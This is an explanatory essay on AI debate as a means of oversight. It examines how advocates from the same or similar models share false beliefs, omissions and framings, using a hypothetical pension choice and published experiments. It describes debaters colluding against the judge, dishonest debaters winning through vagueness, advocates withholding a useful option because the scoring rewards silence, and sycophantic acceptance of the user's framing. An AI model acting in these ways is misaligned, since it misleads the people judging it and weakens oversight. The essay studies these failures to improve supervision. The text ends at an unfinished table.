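# Shared blind spots when opposing AI advocates come from the same or similar models

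## Two AI advocates, one user, and what both can miss

In AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a human or machine judge reads the exchange and decides between them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed it in *AI safety via debate* as a way for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Their central claim is that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie. A judge who could not have found the flaw in one system's answer may still recognise it once the other, equally capable system points it out.

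The same arrangement could help an ordinary user with a hard question about money, health or law. Instead of a single answer, she would read arguments from two opposed advocates, each with a reason to expose what the other hides. But this only works where the two differ in what they know and notice. If both run on the same model, or on models with similar training, they may make the same mistake, accept the same framing of the question and leave out the same consideration. The user is not an expert, and a lively argument between fluent opponents gives her no hint that something is missing.

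### The set-up

The user asks a question with two candidate answers. Software starts two AI instances, called advocates, and instructs each to argue for one answer. They write short arguments over several rounds, and each reads what the other wrote in earlier rounds. A judge then decides between the answers. The judge can be the user, another person or another model, but when the user wants advice, the user is the judge.

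Debate rules vary between experiments. In the zero-sum game that Irving and colleagues described, the agents choose their own answers, which may coincide, and each tries to maximise its probability of winning. Most later experiments assign the answers. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) gives each debater an answer to argue, fixes the number of rounds and hides from the judge the background text that debaters can quote. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), the judge decides when to stop and assigns a probability to each answer, while each AI debater is told to argue its claim to the end. Debaters may write simultaneously or take turns; Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, found that taking turns favours whoever speaks second. The usual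 comparison condition is consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one assigned answer.

A model is a trained network, in practice a large file of numerical weights. An instance is one running copy of a model, with its own instructions and conversation, and a company can run thousands of instances from one set of weights. A family, such as GPT, Claude or Gemini, is a group of models that one company builds in several sizes or generations from related data and methods. The provider is the company that builds the models and sells access to them. A same-model debate is between two instances of one model, and a mixed-provider debate is between models from different companies.

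Published experiments commonly use the same model for both advocates. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, put OpenAI's GPT-4o on both sides, and Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, did the same with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, written for general readers, describes debate as putting a question to "two similar copies of a strong AI model". Using one model is convenient, but it also addresses a concern raised by Irving and colleagues, that a much stronger agent could lie in ways its opponent cannot refute. They noted that using the same weights for both makes the match even. The 2025 experiments by Carro and colleagues are an exception. In those, o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0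 Flash debated one another in a round robin before an AI judge, and five of the six pairings were between models from different providers.

### A pension choice

In a hypothetical case, a 66-year-old retiree can take her pension as a single payment of $300,000 or as $1,700 a month for life. She asks which option is worth more. One advocate argues for the lump sum because she can invest it and leave whatever remains to her children. The other argues for the monthly payments, saying that they add up to more than the lump sum in a little under fifteen years, before interest and tax, and continue even if she lives to 100. Each answers the other's points competently over three rounds, but the transcript is still inadequate for her needs in more than one way.

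Both advocates tell her that she can spread the tax on the lump sum over ten years. In this story, the legislature repealed that rule long ago, and she would owe all the tax in the first year. This is a shared error, a false claim that both advocates accept. The advocate for the monthly payments had a strong reason to challenge it, because the true rule makes the lump sum look worse.

Neither advocate tells her that her former employer's health plan covers only people who draw a monthly pension, so taking the lump sum would end her cover. This is a shared omission, meaning a relevant consideration that neither advocate raises.

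Both advocates also treat the choice as a question of how to get the most money on average. But her husband is seriously ill, and she mainly needs cash at hand for his care. This shared framing does a different kind of damage from a missing fact. If one advocate had mentioned the health cover, the other arguments would have been just as strong, but once the question becomes how to pay for care next spring, most of the transcript is irrelevant.

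All of these are shared blind spots if their cause is something the advocates have in common. How often shared errors make an exchange fail depends on its format. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026), a test of debates among several AI agents, reports a manual classification of 100 failed debates. In 65 of them, the cause was that the agents reinforced one another's incorrect assumptions. Those agents could adopt each other's answers, which an advocate with an assigned side cannot do, so the figure can't be used as an estimate for the pension case. It does show that exchanging arguments can reinforce a mistake as well as expose it.

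For omissions a simple measure is available. Let R be the set of considerations relevant to the user's decision, and let A and B be the sets that the two advocates raise. Adversarial coverage is the share of R that at least one advocate raises:

coverage = |(A ∪ B) ∩ R| / |R|

A joint miss is a consideration in R that appears in neither A nor B. Suppose ten considerations bear on the pension and each advocate raises seven. If both miss the same three, coverage is 70 per cent, the same as with one advocate. If they have no misses in common, coverage is 100 per cent. If each misses any given consideration with probability 0.3, independently of the other, a joint miss has probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and expected coverage is 91 per cent. Each advocate alone scores 70 per cent in all three cases, so a user cannot learn how well a pair will serve her by testing advocates one at a time.

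The measure has limits. Someone other than the advocates has to draw up R, or the matters they omit will be missing from the denominator too. Plain counting also gives the loss of health cover the same weight as a small administrative fee. And a matter counts as covered even if the advocate who raised it got it wrong, as with tax on the lump sum in the retiree's debate, where the rule given was wrong.

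### Collusion and unequal strength

Two other failures can leave the same gap in a transcript. One is collusion, in which the advocates cooperate against the judge. Irving and colleagues warned that rewarding both agents for appearing honest would encourage collusion, since both could lie in ways that sound consistent. A shared blind spot needs no coordination. Even if the two advocates are in separate conversations and can't read each other's words, both will still cite the repealed tax rule if both learned it in training. A strictly competitive game removes the motive to collude but doesn't remove the blind spot.

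The other is a difference in strength, where the stronger advocate gets away with claims that a better opponent would have caught. Swapping the sides helps reveal this, because the better case then tends to move with the stronger model. The swap changes little when the models share a blind spot, because neither mentions the health cover, whichever one argues for the monthly payments.

Reducing either problem can worsen the other. Giving both advocates the same weights removes the difference in strength but makes them as similar as possible. Using a different model for one of them reduces the overlap but again risks making one stronger than the other.

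### What two advocates can share

Two instances of one model share the same weights. Random sampling varies their wording and their instructions assign them different sides, but both lack any fact that training never supplied. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026) tested how far role instructions can make up for this. Three instances of GPT-5.5 Chat, playing a sceptic, a defender of the claim and a domain expert, judged whether a given text supported a given claim. Ji then searched for better wordings of the roles. One rewrite of the sceptic's instructions raised accuracy by 5.83 percentage points, and by 5.00 in a repeat, although the first gain was not statistically significant after correction for the number of alternatives tried. The panel got 49 of the 120 test items wrong under every wording. Ji's roles voted as a panel instead of arguing before a user, and the experiment does not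 show whether a different model would have got those 49 right.

Models with different weights can still have learned the same things. Providers draw much of the text for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from the same public web. If most web pages about pensions still describe the repealed tax rule, models from three companies may all have learned it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both get a multiple-choice question wrong, they often choose the same wrong answer, and that this is more common among more accurate models.

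Providers also train models on synthetic data, which is text written by other models. In distillation, a common form of this, a smaller model learns to imitate a stronger model's outputs. A model's errors can therefore pass to any model trained on its text, including those from other companies. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that models from different families give very similar answers to open-ended requests. It suggests shared data pipelines and contamination by synthetic data as possible causes, but providers keep their training details private and the causes remain unclear. The size of the effect is disputed. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) found that 20 to 32 per cent of answer pairs that express different ideas still meet the earlier paper's threshold for similarity, because answers to the same prompt tend to resemble each other. Pairs in the original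 data meet it two to three times as often, so the shared prompt does not explain all of the similarity.

Post-training shapes how a model answers, mostly through human or AI ratings of its replies. It mainly affects shared framing. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight models with people on requests for personal advice. The models accepted the asker's framing in 90 per cent of replies, compared with 60 per cent for people. The paper also found that the ratings in datasets used for post-training reward socially sycophantic behaviour, meaning behaviour that protects the asker's self-image at the cost of useful correction. A model with that habit will show it on both sides of a debate.

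Some of what these tests score as sycophancy may be courtesy. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) made human-written replies more receptive in tone without changing their conclusions, and the replies then scored as more sycophantic. But the premise is what hurts the retiree, and accepting a premise is more a matter of substance than tone.

A provider or an application places a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before every conversation with a trained model. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, sent 1,000 forum posts to models from four companies, through both the developers' interface and the public apps. The forum's members had judged every poster to be in the wrong. Across the study's tests, the apps generally showed more social sycophancy, which includes accepting the poster's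 framing. At the widest gap, the odds of it were 7.56 times as high in the app as through the developers' interface. The prompt alone may not explain the gap, because apps can also differ from the developers' interface in memory and in how they route requests. On a separate test, which presented a quarrel from each party's side in turn, DeepSeek's model was less sycophantic in the app, where it cleared both parties in 43 per cent of cases, compared with 82.3 per cent through the developers' interface. If a user opens two advocates in one app, both are subject to that app's instructions, memory and routing, whether these raise or lower sycophancy.

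Many systems search the web or a set of documents before answering, and advocates that read the same documents have the same gaps in their evidence. Ji's instances could point out a neglected detail in the evidence they had, but discussion could not add a missing source. In the pension case, the sentence about health cover is in the plan's own booklet, so neither advocate will see it if the search returns only general articles on lump sums.

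The user adds the last layer herself through the wording of her question. Kim and Torr (2025), in *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE*, illustrate this with the flavour enhancer MSG. Asking a model which health risks science has proven MSG to cause makes it more likely to focus on alleged harms and neglect the scientific consensus that MSG is safe. In their tests, such rewordings substantially changed factual accuracy across models. The retiree asked which option is worth more, which set the framing for both advocates before they wrote anything.

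### Which remedy changes which layer

Someone who wants the advocates to differ more has five options: use a persona prompt, take the second advocate from another provider, give each advocate different sources, train one of them differently, or let a person add objections. A persona prompt gives an advocate a role, such as sceptic or pensions lawyer, without changing the model.

| Remedy | Changes | May change in part | Leaves shared |
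|---|---|---|---|
| Persona prompt | System prompt | Nothing further | Weights, pretraining data, synthetic data, post-training, sources, user's wording |
| Other provider | Weights, post-training, usually the system prompt | Pretraining data, synthetic data, sources if each provider runs its own search | User's wording |
| Other sources | Retrieved sources | Nothing further | Weights, pretraining data, synthetic data, post-training, system prompt, user's wording |
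| Other training of one advocate | Weights, post-training | Synthetic data | Pretraining data, system prompt, sources, user's wording |
| Human objection | None of the advocates' own layers; adds material from outside them | User's wording, if the person disputes the question | Everything else |

The user's wording influences both advocates almost regardless of how they differ. Even if they came from two companies and had different documents and training, both would still be answering the question of which option is worth more. A persona prompt that tells one advocate to attack the question itself may weaken this influence, though the wording stays the same. Advocates don't always stay in such roles, however. *From Debate to Deliberation* (2026), which describes a system of AI delegates with assigned roles, lists drift out of role over three or more rounds among its failure modes, and notes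 that even a delegate assigned to challenge the others may soften its objections.

A human objection is different because it doesn't change either advocate. The retiree's daughter, who knows about the illness and has read the booklet, can supply two of the missing points in a sentence each. But she may also have read the same outdated web pages about tax.

### Why both advocates stay silent

Both advocates may leave out a point because neither knows it, because neither thinks of it although both could state it if asked, or because neither gains by raising it although both could. The transcript is the same in all three cases, but the remedies differ.

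In the health cover example, if neither the training data nor the retrieved documents explain how this employer's plan works, either advocate could only guess, even if asked directly. Further rounds of debate do not help and may do harm. *From Debate to Deliberation* describes delegates without the necessary domain knowledge converging on wrong decisions, and calls this the most dangerous of its failure modes because an orderly procedure may make the result seem more reliable than it is. Only the booklet, or a model or person with knowledge of it, can supply the missing information.

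Now suppose both advocates have the booklet. Either could correctly explain what happens to her health cover if asked, but nobody asks, and they discuss only interest rates and life expectancy. A checklist of commonly forgotten costs, or an instruction to search the booklet for consequences beyond the money, might be enough without changing the model.

Whether an advocate gains by raising a fact depends on its incentives. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) defines an assigned advocate's utility as the probability that the judge ends up with that advocate's answer. When the judge must choose between two answers, the two probabilities add up to one, so any fact that moves the judge helps one side. The loss of health cover and the true tax rule are both such facts. An advocate that knew either one and foresaw its effect on the judge would have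 had an incentive to use it.

Both advocates may leave out a point that supports neither answer over the other. Suppose the pension plan would also let the retiree take a quarter of the money in cash and the rest as a smaller monthly pension. That might suit her best, since it would give her cash for her husband's care and keep her health cover, but neither advocate gains by telling her. Length limits add to the problem, because describing the split leaves less room for the advocate's own case. In Carro and colleagues (2026), debaters had 100 words a turn.

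Irving and colleagues' own example has this feature by design. Two agents are asked where to go on holiday. One says Alaska, the other says Bali, and they argue about whether a passport will arrive in time. They do not list every relevant argument, and an agent that switches to Hawaii halfway through should lose, since Bali was already a sufficient reply to Alaska. Each agent can at least start with the best destination it can find, whereas an advocate told to defend the lump sum throughout cannot choose its answer.

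Two questions to a fresh instance with no side to defend can help show why both advocates missed a point. The first is about the point itself, such as "What happens to the health cover?" A wrong or evasive answer suggests that the model lacks the knowledge. The second is an open request for everything that bears on the choice. If the instance can answer the first question but leaves the point off its list, the model knows the point but doesn't raise it unprompted. If the point is on the list but never comes up in the debate, that suggests the contest kept it out. This method is rough because answers vary from run to run, and whoever asks the first question must already know what both advocates missed.

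## The argument that opposition alone brings out what matters

The people who proposed AI debate had good reasons to put one model on both sides. Irving and colleagues relied on the contest to bring out what the judge needs, and did not require the debaters to differ. Since one debater's win is the other's loss, each has a motive to expose whatever the other hides or gets wrong. Two copies are equally able, so neither wins by being cleverer. In *Writeup*, a report on research at OpenAI in the second half of 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues add that each copy knows everything the other knows. If all this holds, a debater that lies faces an opponent that can recognize and explain the lie, and gains by doing so. A model from a second company would then add little except the risk that one debater is stronger.

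Using one model also helps with training. In the original proposal, a model learns to debate by self-play, which means it debates copies of itself and is rewarded for winning. An untrained model therefore starts against an equally weak opponent, and each improvement on one side makes the task harder for the other. Irving and colleagues hope that this leads towards a Nash equilibrium, where neither debater could do better by changing only its own strategy. They expect that both debaters would then tell the truth as convincingly as they can and look for details and counterarguments that the other missed.

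For a false claim or a gap to reach the user's attention in this way, five things have to be true:

1. The advocates' goals conflict.
2. An opponent can find the flaw more easily than the judge can.
3. The opponent in this particular debate knows of the flaw.
4. Raising it improves the opponent's chance of winning.
5. The judge can weigh it once an advocate has raised it.

### Conflicting goals

Irving and colleagues meant the conflict between debaters to come from training that rewards only winning. A person who sets up two AI advocates in a commercial app can create that conflict only through instructions. Carro and colleagues also relied on instructions in their 2026 experiments. They gave Claude Opus 4.5 no further training, told each debater that winning was the primary objective, and forbade it to concede.

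To keep the debaters further apart, they also required every argument to follow from a general belief that fitted the assigned answer. One debate was about whether the United States in the 1970s banned supersonic passenger flights or only supported exploratory research into them. The debater defending the ban, the true answer, had to argue throughout from the fact that working supersonic aircraft exist, while its opponent had to argue as though nobody had ever built a reliable one.

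Carro and colleagues explain that, because developers fine-tune these models to be truthful, both debaters might exploit loose wording to drift towards the same position if the rule were absent. The rule was a precaution, so their results don't show how often this would happen. The worry is greatest when both debaters are copies of one model, because they share the same beliefs about what is true. A user could then read three rounds of apparent disagreement and learn only one view.

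Keeping the advocates apart in this way can also narrow what they say, since each may use only arguments that fit its general belief. If the advocate for the monthly pension had to argue throughout that a steady income is safest, it could hardly mention that the retiree needs cash for the husband's care.

### Finding a false claim and finding a gap

The theory is most convincing where a false answer must contain a false part. Barnes and colleagues illustrate this with prime numbers. One debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. Asked to break the total down, it claims five up to 10, and the opponent says there are four. It then claims two from 6 to 10, and the opponent says there is one. The judge now has to check only those five numbers, of which only 7 is prime. The same method works for totals far too large for the judge to count, because at each step the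 opponent only has to choose the part that contains the error.

Irving and colleagues generalise this by replacing the human judge with a fast procedure H that answers yes or no. With a single debater, an answer to question q succeeds if there is some argument x that H accepts. With an opponent, x must also survive every reply y:

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)

More rounds add alternations of "there is" and "for all". If the number of rounds can grow as a power of the question's length, perfect play gives the right answer to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with memory limited in the same way, however long it takes. As far as anyone knows, a fast judge working alone can solve only a much simpler class. Irving and colleagues call this an analogy and do not expect real systems to reach that limit.

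The guarantee depends on the words "for all". They cover every possible reply, including replies that no existing model would think of. If K is the set of replies that either copy can produce, a real same-model debate tests only this:

∃x ∀y ∈ K: H(q, x, y)

An argument can pass that test and still fail against a reply outside K. In further rounds, the same two copies search K more thoroughly but add nothing to it.

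In their own experiment, Irving and colleagues gave both debaters all the information they needed. The debaters saw an image of a handwritten digit that the judge, a small image classifier, could not see. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing single pixels. Given six random pixels, the judge named the digit correctly 59.4 per cent of the time. When the debaters chose the six pixels and the liar had to name its digit in advance, the honest debater won on 88.9 per cent of images, even though the liar could pick whichever false digit worked best. When the liar did not have to name its digit in advance, the honest debater won on 74.4 per cent.

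Most of the successful lies involved the digits 8 and 9. Irving and colleagues think this is because the rules let debaters reveal only bright pixels. To show that a digit was not an 8, the honest debater would have needed to reveal a dark spot where an 8 would be bright. The format alone can therefore keep a decisive fact from the judge, even when both debaters know it and one would gain from revealing it.

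Omissions are harder for an opponent to catch than false claims, because they don't appear in the transcript and the opponent has to search everything that nobody has said. The debate format can make this easier. Irving and colleagues suggest that when a question depends on many lines of evidence, one debater could summarize them and the other could challenge any part of the summary. If the summary has to end with "nothing else would change your choice", one missing consideration is enough to refute it. In the pension case, the advocate for the lump sum would list investment returns, inheritance and tax, and its opponent could point out the loss of health cover.

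This turns an omission into a false claim, which debate handles better. Irving and colleagues expect summaries to work perfectly when the considerations combine simply, for example by addition, and are unsure about other cases. There is no obvious way to add money and a husband's care, and the opponent still has to know about the health cover.

### What copies know

Barnes and colleagues needed the claim about shared knowledge to address a problem in their trials. People debated physics puzzles in front of other people, and the dishonest debater often won by being vague. In a puzzle about an iceberg with a large air bubble inside, a debater could say that "the iceberg" sinks lower when the air escapes, and mean either the ice alone or the ice with its air, depending on which suited the next reply.

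Their remedy was cross-examination. A debater may question a copy of its opponent from the time of an earlier statement, before the opponent saw where the debate would go. If the copy consistently gives one definition, the honest debater attacks the part of the argument that this definition makes false. If its answers vary, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction. If the debaters are copies of the same AI, the honest one can also predict these answers. In theory, cross-examination extends the problems debate can solve from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that contains PSPACE and is probably larger.

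A commenter on the work of Barnes and colleagues doubted that copies of a model know the same things. If he and a copy of himself were racing to solve separate puzzles, he wrote, he would spend all his time on his own and learn nothing about what the copy had worked out. Debaters might likewise study their own position and neglect the opponent's. Someone replied in the same discussion, proposing that the two share activations, the intermediate values a network computes, as well as weights, which would make them more like one model consulted twice. The person replying also acknowledged a fair amount of uncertainty about such details. Irving and colleagues had already suggested giving each debater access to the other's earlier activations, which they thought would make deliberate lies trivial to discover, though not always to refute.

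The objection weakens the case for relying on a copy to catch lies, but it also suggests that two copies will notice more between them. Suppose one advocate concentrates on investment returns and the other on what monthly pensioners receive. The second may find the health cover when the first does not, and tell the user about it. Two copies that divide the work this way overlook fewer of the same things than two copies with identical thoughts. Sharing activations would probably help them catch lies but reduce some of this variety.

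Differences in effort separate the copies only on matters they can work out or look up. They don't help with the repealed tax rule, because self-interest doesn't make an advocate challenge a claim it also believes.

The instructions that Barnes and colleagues gave their judges make this kind of failure worse. Judges were told to assume that at least one debater is perfectly honest, so that any claim both debaters accept can count as true. Barnes and colleagues admit that the assumption may be false, but argue that it doesn't harm the incentives, because if honesty beats every dishonest strategy under this assumption, the best strategy is an honest one. But an honest advocate can be wrong, as both advocates are about the tax, so the retiree should give their agreement little more weight than one advocate's word.

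Irving and colleagues did consider questions beyond the debaters' knowledge. They want the judge to reward a debater that admits ignorance and successfully argues that the ignorance is justified. But they note that if a debater should admit ignorance and its opponent cannot win by pointing that out, the people running the debate may never notice. The pension advocates are a simple case, since neither suspects it has any ignorance to admit.

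Sometimes a debater knows that an argument is wrong but cannot find the mistake. Barnes and colleagues describe a trial in which a team member, Beth, argued both sides of a question about how far water squirts from two pipes. She was confident that, without friction, the distances had to be equal, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But she could also use the Bernoulli principle, which links faster flow to lower pressure, to argue that they differed. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure that this second argument was wrong, but she could not say where. One person arguing both sides is about as close as people can get to a same-model debate, and in this case neither side could expose the error.

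The prime-counting method breaks down in the same way when the debaters cannot count exactly. Suppose a long argument contains eight evenly spread errors, and the honest debater can only guess which half to challenge. Each guess leaves about half of the remaining errors in the part still under discussion. After three rounds, one error remains on average, and after ten, the chance that any remain is less than 1 per cent. The judge then examines a small, correct piece and wrongly accepts the whole argument. Barnes and colleagues conclude that the honest debater will probably find no error once the number of steps is well above the base-two logarithm of the number of errors.

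*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) addresses a related weakness in the original theory, which assumed that the honest debater could simulate a computation for an exponential number of steps. No real system can do that. In the paper's new protocols, the honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against a dishonest debater that uses exponentially many. This greatly reduces the computation the honest debater needs, but computation cannot make up for a fact missing from both the training data and the documents.

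### Points that help neither advocate

An advocate may know of a consideration but have no reason to raise it, as with the option to take part of the pension in cash. Sometimes raising it would even hurt both sides. Suppose the plan also lets the retiree wait a year before choosing, and raises both offers by the same percentage if she does. By then she would know much more about her husband's care, so waiting might be her best choice.

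If she waits, neither advocate wins. Suppose each has a 50 per cent chance of persuading her, but there is a 60 per cent chance she would wait if she heard that she could. Telling her would then reduce each advocate's chance to 0.4 × 50, or 20 per cent, so both do better by not mentioning that she can wait.

The scoring rule affects this. The table shows each advocate's expected score, as a percentage of a win, when waiting counts as a loss for both and when it counts as a draw worth half a win to each.

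| State of the debate | Nobody mentions waiting | Mentioned, waiting is a loss for both | Mentioned, waiting is a draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 50 and 50 | 20 and 20 | 50 and 50 |
| One side behind | 20 and 80 | 8 and 32 | 38 and 62 |

If draws are allowed, the losing advocate nearly doubles its score by telling the retiree that she can wait. Irving and colleagues describe a similar incentive in the board game Go, where a losing player starts a large fight because only an upset can save the game. A losing debater might search for subtle arguments that might prove important, or it might gamble on a lie. When the debate is level, a draw rule gives neither side a reason to mention waiting, even though that is when the retiree is least sure what to do.

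A more direct remedy is to let the advocates choose their answers, as in the holiday example. An advocate that knew about the "wait a year" option could then open with it.

Taking one advocate from another provider does not solve the problem. The scores in the table depend on the assigned answers and the scoring rule, not on which company built the advocates. The new model may be able to identify the option when the first cannot, but the scoring gives it no more incentive to mention it. It might still do so, because these models are instructed to win but have not been trained to, and post-training also teaches them to be helpful. The user would then learn about the option because of that helpfulness training, despite the contest.

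### What human judges gained

The last premise is about the judge, and early trials were discouraging. Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to reach the correct answer more than 90 per cent of the time after at most ten minutes with a debate. Informal debates were unreliable even when very able, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters dodged questions. They also broke the problem down misleadingly, then made claims that were individually true but led to the wrong answer within that breakdown. An honest debater who could only attack the opponent's framework tended to do worse than one who had established a framework first.

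The team therefore had both debaters present a constructive case at the same time. This protects the judge when the two would approach the question differently. But if two copies of a model start from the same misleading breakdown, as the pension advocates do when both treat the choice as one about money, both cases the judge sees will be built on it.

Recent experiments with AI debaters and human judges are more encouraging. Rahman and colleagues had two instances of GPT-4o argue over whether claims about COVID-19 were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical ones. Experts had checked all 121 claims against scientific articles. Half of the 68 judges held mainstream views on COVID-19 and half held sceptical ones. Each judge gave an answer and a confidence rating, went through three rounds of debate or consultancy, and answered again. The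 AI systems could cite relevant reference sources.

Carro and colleagues used less familiar subjects, such as mirror life and exascale computing, so that most judges would have no strong opinion. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, across ten scientific and technical topics. In the main test, each judge chose a statement, read one debate and chose again. The paper's 507 human judgments come from five experiments, some of which tested group discussion. The comparison between one debate and one consultancy uses 172 of them.

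| Study | Format | Judgments | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 448 | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Consultancy | 448 | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |

In the smaller study, debate moved 19 of the 92 judges from the false statement to the true one and 4 the other way. Consultancy moved 16 of 80 towards the truth and 18 away from it, yet raised average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100. The gain from debate was statistically significant, but the debate judges' accuracy had started ten points below the consultancy group's, so they had more room to improve. They finished less than eight points above guessing. When Carro and colleagues asked 89 other judges a different question on the same topic after the debate, 58.4 per cent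 were right, a result that could be due to chance.

In the larger study, debate beat consultancy by ten points overall, and much of that benefit came from judges with mainstream views. The difference was about 15 points among them, while among sceptical judges it was 4.7 and could have been chance. Judges in a debate always hear both sides. In 140 of the consultancy sessions, the judge began with the right answer and heard only a consultant arguing for a false one. Only 49.3 per cent of these judges still gave the right answer at the end.

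Consultancy is also a weak baseline, because the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time. A user who asks a good model for its own answer would get the right one more than half the time. Both studies therefore support giving people two opposed copies instead of one copy with an assigned position, but the advantage over asking one model for its own answer may be smaller.

Debate helped AI judges less consistently than it helped people. When Carro and colleagues tested judges with no assigned beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85 to 79 per cent, though this drop was not statistically significant. A user who leaves the final decision to another model therefore cannot assume that debate will help that model.

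### Considerations nobody scored

Every question in both studies had two preset answers, one of them true, and the researchers recorded whether the judge picked it. They did not score whether the debaters covered the relevant considerations. If both debaters left out an important piece of evidence and the judge still chose correctly, the debate counted as a success. If the judge chose wrongly, the result looked the same as if the judge had heard good arguments and weighed them badly. In the main test by Carro and colleagues, 42 per cent of judgments were still wrong after debate, and accuracy figures alone cannot show how many of those judges lacked information that neither debater gave them.

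Carro and colleagues had a good reason for using such questions, because on a matter of opinion they could have measured whether debate changed people's minds, but not whether it improved their judgment. The pension choice depends on checkable facts about tax and health cover, but also on how the retiree values cash now against income later. The best answer may be one that neither advocate is defending.

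The designs also made it likely that the honest debater would know what it needed. One side always had a true answer to defend, so neither study covers debates in which both sides are wrong. Carro and colleagues think the facts behind their true statements were probably in the models' training data, and Rahman and colleagues supplied sources. GPT-4o also filtered Rahman and colleagues' claims before the researchers selected from them by hand, so it may have removed some claims that it misunderstood. The retiree's advocates, by contrast, don't have the current tax rule, and they have the plan's booklet only if someone supplies it.

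In Rahman and colleagues' debates, the judges could also question the debaters between rounds, which may account for part of the gain. Neither study ran a mixed-provider debate on the same questions, so neither can show whether a second model would have exposed more.

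## What happens when one model debates itself

Experiments in which a model debates itself follow two main designs. In one, software keeps the advocates on opposite sides as they argue before a judge, like the retiree's advocates. In the other, several copies of a model answer the same question, read one another's answers and can then revise their own. These copies are peers rather than advocates, and the group's answer is usually the majority's final answer.

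Most of the evidence that same-model debate becomes an echo chamber comes from debates between peers, where a model can drop a correct answer because the others disagree with it. But a false belief shared by copies of a model is there before the debate begins, so it can cause errors whether the copies debate as peers or as opposing advocates.

### How peers settle on a shared mistake

The echo-chamber claim comes from a theoretical result in *Multi-LLM Debate* (Estornell and Liu, 2024), which analyses a debate among n peer models. Each model first answers a question x alone. In every later round, it reads the question and all n answers from the previous round, including its own, and answers again.

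Their analysis uses latent concepts, which are the unstated ideas behind a piece of text. For a question about tax on a pension, one concept might be the repealed rule and another the current law. A model reads the question, infers which concepts probably lie behind it, and answers accordingly. Estornell and Liu assume that once a model has inferred a concept, the question and the other answers have no further effect on its reply. Other models can therefore influence it only by changing which concept it finds likely. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that model i writes reply z in the next round:

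P(z | x, Z, φᵢ) ∝ Σ_θ P(z | θ, φᵢ) · P(x | θ, φᵢ) · P(θ | φᵢ) · ∏ⱼ P(zⱼ | θ, φᵢ)

Here θ is a concept, φᵢ stands for everything about model i, including its training, and Z is the set of previous replies z₁ to zₙ. The product at the end of the formula represents the influence of the replies the model has read. Without it, the formula describes what the model would write alone.

For example, suppose a model reads the tax question and considers the repealed rule twice as likely to be correct as the current law. Suppose also that each reply stating the repealed rule multiplies those odds by three, and each reply stating the current law divides them by three. Three copies answer, two with the repealed rule and one with the current law. In the next round, the odds for every copy, including the one that was right, are 2 × 3 × 3 ÷ 3, or 6 to 1, so confidence in the repealed rule rises from 67 to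 86 per cent. If all three copies now state the repealed rule, the odds in the following round are 2 × 3 × 3 × 3, or 54 to 1, which is about 98 per cent, even though no copy has looked up the law.

Multiplying treats every reply as separate evidence. This would make sense if three people had each checked the law, but the copies all learned the rule from the same training data.

Estornell and Liu prove that as a group of identical models grows, the probability that the most likely concept stays the same from one round to the next approaches 1. They also prove that as more replies express the same concept, whichever models wrote them, the next reply comes to depend only on that concept and not on the dissenting replies or the question.

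They also define a misconception. A model has one about the true concept θ* if some wrong concept θ′ seems to it a better explanation of more than half the questions that θ* generates:

P[ P(x | θ′, φ) > P(x | θ*, φ) ] > 1/2, for questions x drawn from θ*

The expected proportion of correct answers in the final round falls as more models share the same misconception. Estornell and Liu add that adding models is unlikely to help because their training data overlap so much. This is a judgement about how companies train models, not part of the proof.

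The theorems are consistent with debate doing better than a single model. Estornell and Liu tested four models on four benchmarks, with six copies of a model debating for ten rounds. Ordinary debate beat the single model in 15 of the 16 comparisons, though many of the gains were small. GPT-3.5's accuracy in arithmetic rose from 53 to 88 per cent. Arithmetic slips are probably often random, so other copies can correct them, but every copy has learned the same false tax rule.

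In another test, they chose an answer at random, arranged for some of eleven replies to give it, and showed all eleven to a model. The more replies gave the chosen answer, the more likely the model was to repeat it. Showing the model only the five most dissimilar replies weakened this effect. Such a filter can protect a correct minority answer, but it can't help if every reply contains the repealed rule.

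Only part of this theory applies to the retiree. The proofs concern groups that grow without limit, but she has only two advocates, and they cannot converge on one answer because they are instructed not to. However, the part of the formula that describes a model on its own is the same for both copies, so both start out treating the repealed rule as still in force.

### What peers lose by conferring

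In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) tested whether copies of a model gain anything by reading one another's answers. Teams of ten copies of a small open model, with no assigned roles, revised their answers over three rounds before a vote. For comparison, ten copies revised alone, and ten others revised after reading reasoning about unrelated problems. The questions came from GSM-Hard, a set of arithmetic problems with unusually large numbers, and from difficult parts of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

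| Model and test | One attempt, one copy | After reading peers | After reading unrelated reasoning | After revising alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
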